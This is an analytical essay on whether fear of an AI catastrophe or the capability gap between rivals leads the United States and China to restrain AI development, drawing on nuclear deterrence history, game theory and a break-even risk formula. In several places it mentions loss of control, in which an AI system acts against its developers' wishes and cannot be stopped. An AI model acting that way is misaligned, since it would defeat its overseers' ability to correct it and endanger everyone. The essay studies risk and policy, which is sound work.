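# Fear of an AI catastrophe and restraint between rivals

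## Two explanations of why rivals hold back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Superintelligence, sometimes shortened to ASI, is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Exact definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) requires only that it can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. States and companies compete to build such systems first because the winner may gain wealth, influence and military power. Some of the people leading these efforts also fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

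Most writers on the subject are thinking of the United States and China. Both were among the twenty-eight countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, count the declaration among the signs that governments now take catastrophic AI risk more seriously. A year after it was signed, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both statements and warn that a race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, so the idea that both countries are racing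 is partly an American one.

Officials in Washington and Beijing might both believe that a rushed AI system could ruin both countries. Either government could require longer tests, cap the size of the systems its companies train, or pause the work. Restraint means slowing, limiting or halting a development that an actor could pursue faster. Its opposite, reckless development, means building or deploying AI faster than anyone can establish that it is safe, which endangers others too. What would lead one of these governments, or one of its companies, to choose restraint?

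### Fear of damage, or distance between rivals

One explanation is that rivals fear what strategists call unacceptable damage, meaning damage so great that no gain could make up for it. A government that believes AI could cause such damage slows down to protect itself. It hardly matters whether the government is ahead or behind, because an AI system out of control would ruin both sides.

The other explanation is that restraint depends on the capability gap, which is how far one rival is ahead of another in the ability to build the technology. A country with a long lead can take months for safety work and stay ahead, but a country only weeks ahead can't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, partly because he thought a healthy lead would give it time to get safety right.

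Both explanations involve fear. In the first, it is fear of a catastrophe that would strike both sides. Officials who dread a Chinese victory are also afraid, but that fear gives them a reason to hurry.

If fear explains restraint, restraint should rise with the probability and severity of catastrophe that leaders perceive, and it should vary little with the capability gap between rivals. Two equally frightened governments, one two years ahead and the other two months ahead, would slow down by about the same amount. If capability explains restraint, restraint should change with the gap even when fear stays constant. The same officials, with the same beliefs about the danger, would slow down in one year and speed up in another because a rival had drawn closer or dropped back. The capability explanation does not by itself predict the direction of the change, because a long lead might make a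 government more patient or tempt it to make its lead decisive.

An ideal test would change one factor while holding the other fixed, but history offers few such cases. A surprisingly capable new model, for example, can frighten everybody and change the order of the race at the same time. Public statements are also a poor measure of fear, since a company that is ahead may gain from rules that slow its competitors, and one that is behind may gain from dismissing the danger.

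Even a refusal to pause alone is ambiguous evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a simulation in which a leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whereas a joint pause leaves the gap unchanged. The paper uses this to argue that rivals can gain from restraint together when neither would accept it alone. A government that rejects a solo pause but accepts a joint one may be guarding its lead, or it may have noticed that the danger remains while the other side keeps working.

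Several writers expect competition to outweigh fear. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), citing the American and Soviet arms build-up, in which each side kept making weapons that could destroy them both. These forecasts rely on analogy with the Cold War, which also gives some reason to expect restraint, because the superpowers never fired those weapons at each other.

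Both explanations could also be partly right. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state prefers to pause only if the harm from losing control exceeds a threshold, and that threshold depends on the gap. If the real world works this way, fear makes states hold back, but the gap determines how much fear is needed.

### The risk that leaders perceive

A government can act only on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the actual risk. For many dangers, such as floods and air crashes, the difference is small because long records bring beliefs closer to the facts. No such record exists for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss it as science fiction. If they do, the actual risk could rise for years without restraining anyone. Conversely, an imaginary danger can restrain governments as much as a real one if they believe in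 it.

Existing beliefs about the risk vary widely. Roussel and colleagues assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes on that scale. Roussel and colleagues call this a tail risk, meaning an outcome of low or unknown probability whose damage is so great that it can dominate the decision. Fifteen per cent is close to the chance of rolling a six on a die, which is not especially low, so "unknown" probably matters more here than "low".

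Scholars of deterrence put the same weight on perception. To deter someone is to persuade them that the costs and risks of an act outweigh its benefits. In *What Deters and Why*, a study of how to prevent invasions, Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) argue that a defender's preparations matter only through their effect on the perceptions of the state considering an attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise writes that the effectiveness of a threat is "in the eye of the beholder". Mazarr and colleagues give the example of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Soviet leaders were so preoccupied with the risk of losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading. A government could plausibly be just as preoccupied with losing an AI race.

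Schaub (2009) describes an adversary who compares the expected value of complying with the expected value of defying. Deterrence by punishment threatens the adversary with harm for defying, and deterrence by denial threatens to reduce the benefits of defying. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the two terms to a 1961 work by Snyder. Troops dug in along a border deter by denial, because the invader expects to fail. A promise to bomb the invader's cities whether or not the invasion succeeds deters by punishment. Mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers is the extreme case of deterrence by punishment.

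The two explanations of restraint roughly match the distinction between punishment and denial. Fear of an AI catastrophe resembles punishment because the act may lead to terrible harm, but no adversary has to threaten or inflict it. A wide capability gap can work like denial, since a follower far behind may decide not to sprint if it expects to lose anyway. But denial does not explain why a leader would slow down.

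### The break-even risk

How probable must a catastrophe be before fear of it outweighs the prize? Let W be the value of the prize if all goes well, D the size of the loss if it does not, and p the probability of catastrophe. Set the value of the status quo, in which the actor does nothing, at zero. Acting then has the expected value

(1 − p)W − pD.

This is greater than zero when W is greater than p(W + D), so acting pays only if

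p < W / (W + D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which acting and not acting are equally good in expectation. It depends only on the ratio of loss to prize. It is 50% if the loss is as large as the prize, 10% if the loss is nine times the prize, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the prize.

The formula can also be used to infer how an official weighs the loss against the prize. An official who accepts the 15% figure and still wants to race must think the loss is less than about 5.7 times the prize. That is hard to reconcile with believing that the catastrophe is human extinction, unless the official values the prize enormously or is comparing it with something other than the status quo.

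A nuclear first strike has the same structure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, where V is the prize, π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the loss if the enemy retaliates, and I is the cost of the attack. Waiting is worth roughly zero because the peace holds. If I is zero and p stands for 1 − π, this equation reduces to the earlier break-even formula. A positive cost makes the attacker a little more cautious. If the loss is nine times the prize and the attack costs a tenth of the prize, the break-even risk falls from 10% to 9%. The enemy's ability to strike back matters far more. If retaliation is nearly certain, p is close to 1 and no plausible prize is large enough to justify a strike.

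In practice, "unacceptable damage" has to mean a loss that is very large relative to the prize, with a break-even risk that is tiny but above zero. If the phrase were taken literally, D would be infinite, the break-even risk would be zero, and the actor would refuse any chance of catastrophe. Governments do not behave like that. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

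The formula is hard to apply to AI mainly because it values holding back at zero. In a race, the rival may win if the actor holds back. Suppose that holding back is worth −L, where L is what the actor expects to lose by it. Acting is then worthwhile if p < (W + L)/(W + D). When holding back was worth zero and the loss from catastrophe was nine times the prize, the break-even risk was 10%. It becomes 20% if L equals the prize, and 50% if L is four times the prize. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so that L equals D, should race at any risk short of certainty, which is the position behind the slogan "Better dead than Red". The capability gap also affects L, because the expected loss from holding back depends on how likely the rival is to get there first.

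### Two games

The formula has a single decision-maker. With two, each must also guess what the other will do, and game theory has two standard models of this situation. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed. In the second, the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together. Each will stay at his post if he trusts the other to stay, and will go after a hare if he does not.

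With "restraint" for cooperation and "racing" for its opposite, the general forms are these:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's ranking, best first | Racing alone; both restrained; both racing; restrained alone | Both restrained; racing alone; both racing; restrained alone |
| Best reply to a restrained rival | Race | Restraint |
| Best reply to a racing rival | Race | Race |
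| Stable outcomes | Both racing | Both restrained, or both racing |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The two games differ only in the top two places of the ranking, but this matters a lot in practice. Promises do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to break its word even when it is sure the other will keep theirs. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep its word as long as it trusts the other, and the difficulty is building that trust, so some writers call the game a trust dilemma.

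Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. The familiar defence of racing is that if we do not build the technology, our rivals will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes that argument as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that advocates of racing see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues think it could be either, depending on whether the perceived risk of haste outweighs the perceived advantage of coming first.

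Fear can therefore be represented in these games through the players' preferences. If fear of a shared catastrophe makes each side prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the top two outcomes swap places and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The table can't represent a capability gap, because the two sides in it are interchangeable, with no leader or follower. Testing the second explanation requires a model with unequal players.

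## What nuclear history says about fear of damage and the balance of forces

During the Cold War, both superpowers came to fear damage they could not bear, while the balance between their arsenals shifted from an American monopoly to a large American lead and then to rough equality. Strategists still disagree about how much that balance mattered.

### A force that survives the first blow

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not need to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. Retaliation does not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the belief that there is a good chance, is enough to deter an attack. Brodie concluded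 that it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other.

By the break-even formula, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack if the attacker would lose far more than it could gain. Adding another thousand bombs to the attacker's arsenal doesn't change this unless they reduce the chance of retaliation below the break-even risk.

But this argument assumes that some of the victim's weapons survive the attack and that someone is able and willing to fire them. Brodie therefore made protecting retaliatory forces the first task of American security policy, and he thought a secret monopoly of the bomb would be disastrous for peace. He also thought one power might take an enormous lead through better aircraft and rockets, at least until both reached a level beyond which further progress "may matter little". On his account, then, the capability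 gap matters until both sides can retaliate.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought that level was hard to reach. He argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959) that a retaliatory force had to operate safely in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite the enemy's shelters. Bombers parked at a few known bases might not survive the attack.

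Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to define how much surviving force was enough. His standard, "assured destruction", required American forces to be able to destroy a set share of Soviet society after absorbing a first strike. In 1965 he set the share at a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. By 1968 it had fallen to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. Barnett (2001), in *What Deters?*, calls the standard a "rubber ruler".

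Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, later published the arithmetic behind these figures in their book *How Much Is Enough?* They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 74 million Soviet citizens and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Another 400 would kill 22 million more people but raise the share of industry destroyed only to 77%. McNamara's numbers thus roughly marked the point at which more weapons stopped adding much destruction, and were not based on knowledge of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Once the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States, the two countries were in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each can destroy the other even after being struck first.

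McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought deterrence depended much less on such calculations. He introduced the term "existential deterrence" in a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books. As Barnett, a critic, summarises the reasoning, an attacker cannot know how accurate its missiles will be in war, how many enemy weapons will survive, or whether the enemy will fire on warning. It must therefore expect at least one weapon to get through, and that prospect is enough to deter it. If so, small arsenals suffice, and the plans for using them hardly matter.

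In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when neither side can protect its people by winning, war between them should be unlikely and crises should be rare. He also argued that the outcome of a crisis should depend mainly on which side cares more about the issue, and little on which has more warheads. Jervis knew that American officials often acted as though numbers still mattered, and he thought they were wrong.

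An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1964 objected that nobody could know how much damage an enemy would find unacceptable, since an enemy has different values and may change its mind under pressure. Barnett adds that states have borne enormous losses. Germany and Japan fought on under devastating bombing, and at Brest-Litovsk in 1918 Soviet Russia gave up 34% of its population and 54% of its industry. Wilson also doubts that threats against cities deter as well as most people assume. But a government already at war faces a different choice from one deciding whether to start a war. Soviet Russia accepted its losses at Brest-Litovsk to get out of a war, so the episode is weak evidence that it would have started one expecting to lose as much.

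### The threat that leaves something to chance

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) makes it harder to deter acts less extreme than a nuclear attack. If the Soviet army had taken West Berlin, an American president who answered with nuclear war would have destroyed his own country too, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that threat.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggests that a state can threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. Accidents are more likely in a crisis because forces go on alert, officers have less time to check a warning, and each government may misread what the other is doing. A state that provokes a crisis therefore raises the chance of a war that neither side has chosen. The threat is credible even if no leader would choose a suicidal war, because whether war breaks out is partly outside anyone's control.

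A limited war can serve the same purpose. Western troops in Europe might have been too few to stop a Soviet army, but fighting them would have raised the risk of a general war. Schelling compares them to a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off that war, so the danger grows as the invader advances. If the enemy ignores a threat of certain war, the threatener must carry it out or back down, but if the threat is only a one-in-twenty risk of war, both sides still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it.

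Making an enemy undo something, which strategists call compellence, is harder than deterring it from acting. In Schelling's example, a person in a boat wants the other passenger to row. His threat to drown them both wouldn't be believable, but rocking the boat gives the other passenger a reason to row. A state can similarly impose a small, continuing risk of war until its rival complies. Schelling's figure of 1% a week comes to about 4% after four weeks and 41% after a year, so the method makes sense only if the rival can comply quickly. A larger weekly risk might start the war before the rival had time to give way.

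Surviving a nuclear crisis does not prove that it was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove that the gun is empty. Leaders can therefore remain afraid even though their worst fear has never come true. Brodie thought deterrence worked well partly because people feared that it might fail, according to a late work quoted in a 1983 lecture in The New York Review of Books.

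### The risk Kennedy ran over Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later put the American arsenal at about 5,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet arsenal at about 300. Despite this advantage, Kennedy did not bomb the sites, as his military chiefs urged. General Maxwell Taylor had told him that an attack could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

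*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) examines the reasoning of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis and finds that the feasibility of nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American policy. Ruiz and Preble (2026) begin their argument in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* with the same crisis, and say Kennedy himself recognised that superiority was of little use. Paul Nitze, a defence official who advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought instead that American superiority had helped make Khrushchev back down.

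The break-even risk helps show what Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba implied about how he weighed the missiles against nuclear war. Here W is the value of removing the missiles and D is the loss from nuclear war, both measured against leaving the missiles in place. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, reported that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. At one in three, the blockade was worthwhile only if D was less than twice W. At even odds, D had to be less than W. Kennedy is very unlikely to have thought the missiles were nearly as bad as nuclear war. Bundy later put the nuclear risk at no more than one in a hundred. At one in a hundred, the blockade was worthwhile if D was less than 99 times W.

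Kennedy's own estimate makes more sense if he also thought it was dangerous to leave the missiles in place. He feared that Khrushchev would next force a confrontation over Berlin. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of nuclear war was 25% with a blockade and 20% without one. The blockade would then have been worthwhile if D was less than 15 times W. If inaction had carried no risk, D would have had to be less than 3 times W. A frightened leader may therefore accept a high risk of war because the alternative looks almost as dangerous.

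Kennedy's restraint is good evidence that fear of damage can hold a leader back, because he decided against an air strike despite a lead of about seventeen to one in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles is harder to interpret. He was behind in both nuclear weapons and conventional forces around Cuba, but he also had strong reasons to fear a war whatever the balance of forces.

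### The case for the balance of forces

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, agrees with Schelling that a crisis is a contest in taking risks. He argues that the side with more nuclear weapons has an advantage because it would probably suffer less in a war. Under the formula, a state that would lose 49 times the value of the prize will accept a risk of up to 2%, while a rival that would lose 99 times its value will accept only 1%, so the rival should give way first. On this account, nuclear superiority matters because it changes how much damage each side fears.

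This works only if leaders can distinguish between levels of damage and, during a crisis, between a 1% risk and a 2% risk. Jervis would deny that they can. A president who expects to lose forty cities may be no bolder than one who expects to lose eighty.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenge Brodie's premise instead. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they argue that retaliatory forces are harder to keep safe than the theory of MAD assumes, because better sensors and more accurate missiles can make once-secure weapons vulnerable. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and found a good chance that it would destroy all of them. The result depended on surprise and on Russian forces being on low alert. It also doesn't show that a president would order such an attack, since he would have to be almost certain of success before risking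 retaliation. A defender, though, might well see the same result as a reason to build more missiles.

Something like this seems to have happened in the Cold War. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders kept competing through the 1970s because they doubted that mutual assured destruction was secure and hoped to gain from improving their weapons. Green and Austin Long had earlier found signs that Soviet officials worried about whether their own forces would survive. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if an attack silenced the leadership. The system suggests that the Soviet government did not take its ability to retaliate for granted.

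AI could revive these doubts by finding submarines or mobile missiles that are now hidden. According to the Modern War Institute essay, it is also likely to help the side hiding them, through decoys and faked data. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon thinks that even AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender would have too many ways to adapt.

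### Two studies of threats and crises

Two articles in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* appeared to reach opposite results. One was by Kroenig and the other by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who asked whether nuclear weapons help a state make others do what it wants.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Crises between nuclear-armed states, drawn from the International Crisis Behavior project | Militarized Compellent Threats, a dataset covering 1918 to 2001 |
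| Size | 52 observations, each recording one state's position against one opponent | More than 200 threats |
| Comparison | States with more warheads than their opponent, and states with fewer | Threats by nuclear-armed states, and threats by other states |
| Outcome | Whether the state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | Whether the target complied with the demand |
| Result | The state with more warheads was more likely to prevail | Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed |

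The findings can both be correct because the studies compared different things. Kroenig looked only at states that both had nuclear weapons and asked whether having more helped. Most of the threats Sechser and Fuhrmann studied involved at least one state without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a narrower measure of success, which required a state to compel another to do something. A state that prevents an attack may achieve its basic goals in a crisis without meeting that standard. Ruiz and Preble say that the case for superiority confuses deterrence with compellence, and Kroenig's measure does mix the two.

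Kroenig's sample is also smaller than its 52 observations suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that it consists of 26 pairs of states, each entered once from either side. Many of the crises date from years when the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union, which makes the effect of warheads hard to separate from that of other American strengths. Kroenig's result held when he controlled for conventional power, but with so few crises, coding a handful of them differently could affect it. Sechser and Fuhrmann have a larger sample, but it includes many disputes in which nuclear use was never plausible, and these are weak evidence about a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

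Neither study measured restraint in building weapons. At most, Kroenig's result suggests that a nuclear state can gain from having a larger arsenal than its rival, which would give it a reason to keep building.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* on the climate after a nuclear war. They calculated that smoke from burning cities, together with dust, could block so much sunlight that temperatures on land would fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even a war of 100 megatons, a small fraction of the superpowers' arsenals, might have serious effects if the bombs fell on cities. An attacker could therefore ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back.

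This is close to the ideal test described earlier, because the damage people expected from a nuclear war rose suddenly while the balance of forces stayed much the same. If fear of damage determined the size of arsenals, the superpowers should have begun to cut them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet stockpile instead grew from about 36,000 warheads in 1983 to about 40,000 in 1986. The American stockpile stayed near 23,000.

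Both leaders had heard of the danger of nuclear winter. In an interview with *The New York Times* in February 1985, Ronald Reagan recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of American and Russian scientists on nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But the US defence department, under Caspar Weinberger, told Congress in 1985 that the findings supported existing policy, including new weapons and research on missile defence.

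Gorbachev's remark deserves some weight, but he made it more than a decade later, and people often remember their motives as nobler than they were. Reagan had already said in April 1982, well before the study appeared, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The timing of later events also fits the theory poorly. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate scientists, had concluded that the cooling would be much milder. In December 1987, after the best-known estimate of the danger had come down, the superpowers signed their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

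Other causes explain the later cuts better. Gorbachev wanted to relieve an economy burdened by military spending, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident showed him what radioactive contamination could do. Relations between the two governments improved, and inspectors could for the first time visit missile sites to check compliance. The two sides signed the first treaty that greatly reduced their long-range nuclear forces in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and most of the reduction in warheads came after that. The prospect of nuclear winter may have strengthened both leaders' dislike of these weapons, but there is little sign that it determined how quickly they made the cuts.

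This test can show little about decisions to start a nuclear war. Mutual assured destruction had already made such a war unacceptable, so the prospect of an even worse one would not have changed many decisions. The test bears on decisions to build weapons, and the added fear had no visible effect on those for several years.

### Fear of war and the decision to build

*U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, observes that few countries have needed nuclear weapons less than the United States to protect themselves from invasion, yet none has worked harder to build large numbers of them with the most sophisticated means of delivery.

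Fear of total war led to thousands of extra nuclear weapons, partly because the United States had promised to protect its allies. A threat to destroy Soviet cities on behalf of West Germany was hard to believe, so NATO adopted smaller battlefield weapons, intended to make a smaller nuclear war possible. The lecture in The New York Review of Books recounts a 1955 exercise in which NATO estimated that 268 bombs on German soil would kill between 1.5 and 1.7 million people in under three days.

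Fear of nuclear attack held leaders back from war, but it also encouraged them to keep building weapons. Launching a warhead may bring immediate ruin, while adding one to a silo hardly changes the risk of war and may seem to reduce it by making retaliation more certain. If a rival is improving its missiles, leaders also fear that doing nothing will leave them without a deterrent.

Fear did sometimes limit development. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, partly because people feared radioactive fallout. All three continued testing underground. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to restrict missile defences, which threatened each side's ability to retaliate. In both cases the rivals accepted the limits together and kept their deterrents.

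The nuclear record suggests that officials who believe an advanced AI system is dangerous only when misused will keep building it and be careful about how they use it. Fear would slow development only if they believed that building the system could cause the disaster, or that falling behind would harm them less than they now think.

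## How an AI catastrophe differs from nuclear retaliation as a deterrent

States threaten nuclear retaliation to frighten their rivals. Fear of an AI catastrophe may not count as deterrence, because nobody threatens to cause one.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters people only if they also believe "and if you stop I won't". A deterrent is therefore conditional, combining a threat of damage if you act with an assurance of none if you hold back. Without the assurance, the threat gives you no reason to stop, because you expect to be harmed either way.

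### The threat and the assurance

During the Cold War, officials knew what a nuclear warhead would do but argued about whether anyone would fire it. That doubt weakened American promises to defend West Berlin. It does not apply if a company loses control of an AI system it has trained and the system does enormous harm, because no enemy has to decide to inflict that harm. Officials can still doubt that the harm would happen, but their disagreement is about what the system would do, which a show of resolve cannot settle.

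Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes threats and promises from measures a state takes in advance, such as protecting a data centre against missiles. An attacker must account for that protection whatever it decides. The danger from an unsafe AI system is like the protection because nobody can impose it as a punishment or lift it as a reward.

The assurance is much weaker than in the nuclear case, because a government that stops its own project still faces the danger from its rival's. Suppose each of two projects has an independent 10% chance of ruining both countries. If both go ahead, the total risk is 19%, and if one government stops, the risk is still 10%. But if the race ends as soon as one side succeeds, only one system is ever built, and a government that stops lets its rival build it. The risk then stays at 10% if the two projects are equally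 safe. If the rival is more careless and its system carries a 20% risk, a government that would otherwise have won doubles the danger by stopping.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls it a "suicide region" when Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Because everyone shares the risk of ruin but only the winner gets the prize, each government accepts the risk as part of competing. Similarly, in formal models of the race, a loss that leader and follower suffer equally can cancel out of the choice between leading and following.

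The essay's conclusion depends on the assumption that the loser forfeits its sovereignty. James Fearon gives reasons to doubt this in the chapter on AGI and the nuclear revolution in Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects the same to hold for a nuclear state that comes second in the race to AGI. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one.

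If Fearon is right, China or the United States could survive coming second, though it could still lose wealth and influence. The expected loss from holding back, L in the break-even formula, would then be smaller than the Lowy essay implies, so a moderate fear of catastrophe would be enough to justify restraint. However, Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act with their own agency, which is the danger that matters most here. He also argues that if AGI would confer almost unlimited power, racing for it would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with it.

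### Self-deterrence and entanglement

In *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, Michaels (2024) counts a state as self-deterred if it holds back for fear of consequences other than those its adversary has threatened.

One of Michaels's examples is poison gas. Germany did not use it against Poland in 1939 or Norway in 1940, though neither country could have retaliated in kind. Churchill did not threaten to retaliate on the Soviet Union's behalf until May 1942. German leaders may have seen no military advantage in gas, or have remembered it with horror from the previous war. Michaels thinks it is at least as plausible that they feared hostile world opinion and a wider chemical war.

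A second example comes from American planning around 1980, when officials wanted to deter a Soviet invasion of Iran. The CIA estimated that Soviet forces would need at most 14 weeks to overcome strong Iranian resistance, but would then need 300,000 to 500,000 men to occupy the country. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to fear what would follow a victory. A government that wins a race to superintelligence but can't control the result would be in a similar position.

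The political scientist T. V. Paul defines self-deterrence more narrowly, as restraint out of concern for one's reputation on moral, legal or similar grounds. His definition covers a developer who fears public condemnation but not one who fears being unable to control its own system. Michaels finds this too restrictive, and his wider definition is more useful for AI because the fear is mainly of physical ruin.

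A weakness of self-deterrence is that the feared consequence may be imaginary. In the 1930s British leaders overestimated the damage that German bombers could do, which made their policy more timid. Michaels, drawing on Lawrence Freedman, adds that an adversary can encourage such fears with a few hints. Governments may therefore distrust each other's warnings about AI, since a state gains if its rival slows down out of fear.

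Entanglement is another source of restraint that requires no threat. Two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack on one would seriously hurt the other. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of China's dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank objected that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. An AI system that crippled American ports or banks would likewise hurt Chinese exporters, whichever country had built it. Entanglement therefore gives both governments a reason to prevent AI disasters of moderate size. It adds little to the fear of a disaster that would ruin both countries directly, and it would hardly restrain a country with few economic ties.

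### Kahn's doomsday machine and two AI cases

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described a hypothetical machine that passes Schelling's test almost perfectly (*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, Kahn, 2014). A computer receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode there, it sets off a buried device that kills everyone on Earth. The threat is credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out. The assurance is good too, provided the computer has no coding errors, because the device goes off only if the enemy attacks.

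The enemy must also know that the machine exists. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls that in the film *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviet leader installs one before telling the world about it. A rogue American commander then sends a bomber, and its single bomb triggers the machine.

Kahn was surprised to find that everybody considered such a machine unacceptable. According to a Hudson Institute paper on his work, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine is certainly frightening, but once triggered it leaves no room for a human decision. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather give way to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

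That is nearly the opposite of "Better dead than Red", and it suggests that fear of destroying everyone can outweigh fear of losing. But it is only Kahn's impression of the people he talked to. The doomsday machine also offered its owner nothing except deterrence. Officials who hope AI will make their country rich and powerful may accept dangers from it that they would never accept from such a machine.

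Kahn's machine goes off in response to an enemy's action, but an AI system that may ruin everyone would fail because of something its own developer did. A developer that holds back for fear of this has deterred itself. The danger gives its rival no similar reason to stop work, and may even encourage the rival to hurry if the rival believes its own system would be safer.

A country that is behind in AI could also turn the danger into a conditional threat by announcing that it will develop AI recklessly unless the leading country sells it advanced chips. This is compellence, and it resembles rocking the boat in Schelling's example. Fearon's auction helps explain the appeal of such a threat, since a country that can't match the leader's chips may still be willing to take a bigger risk than the leader.

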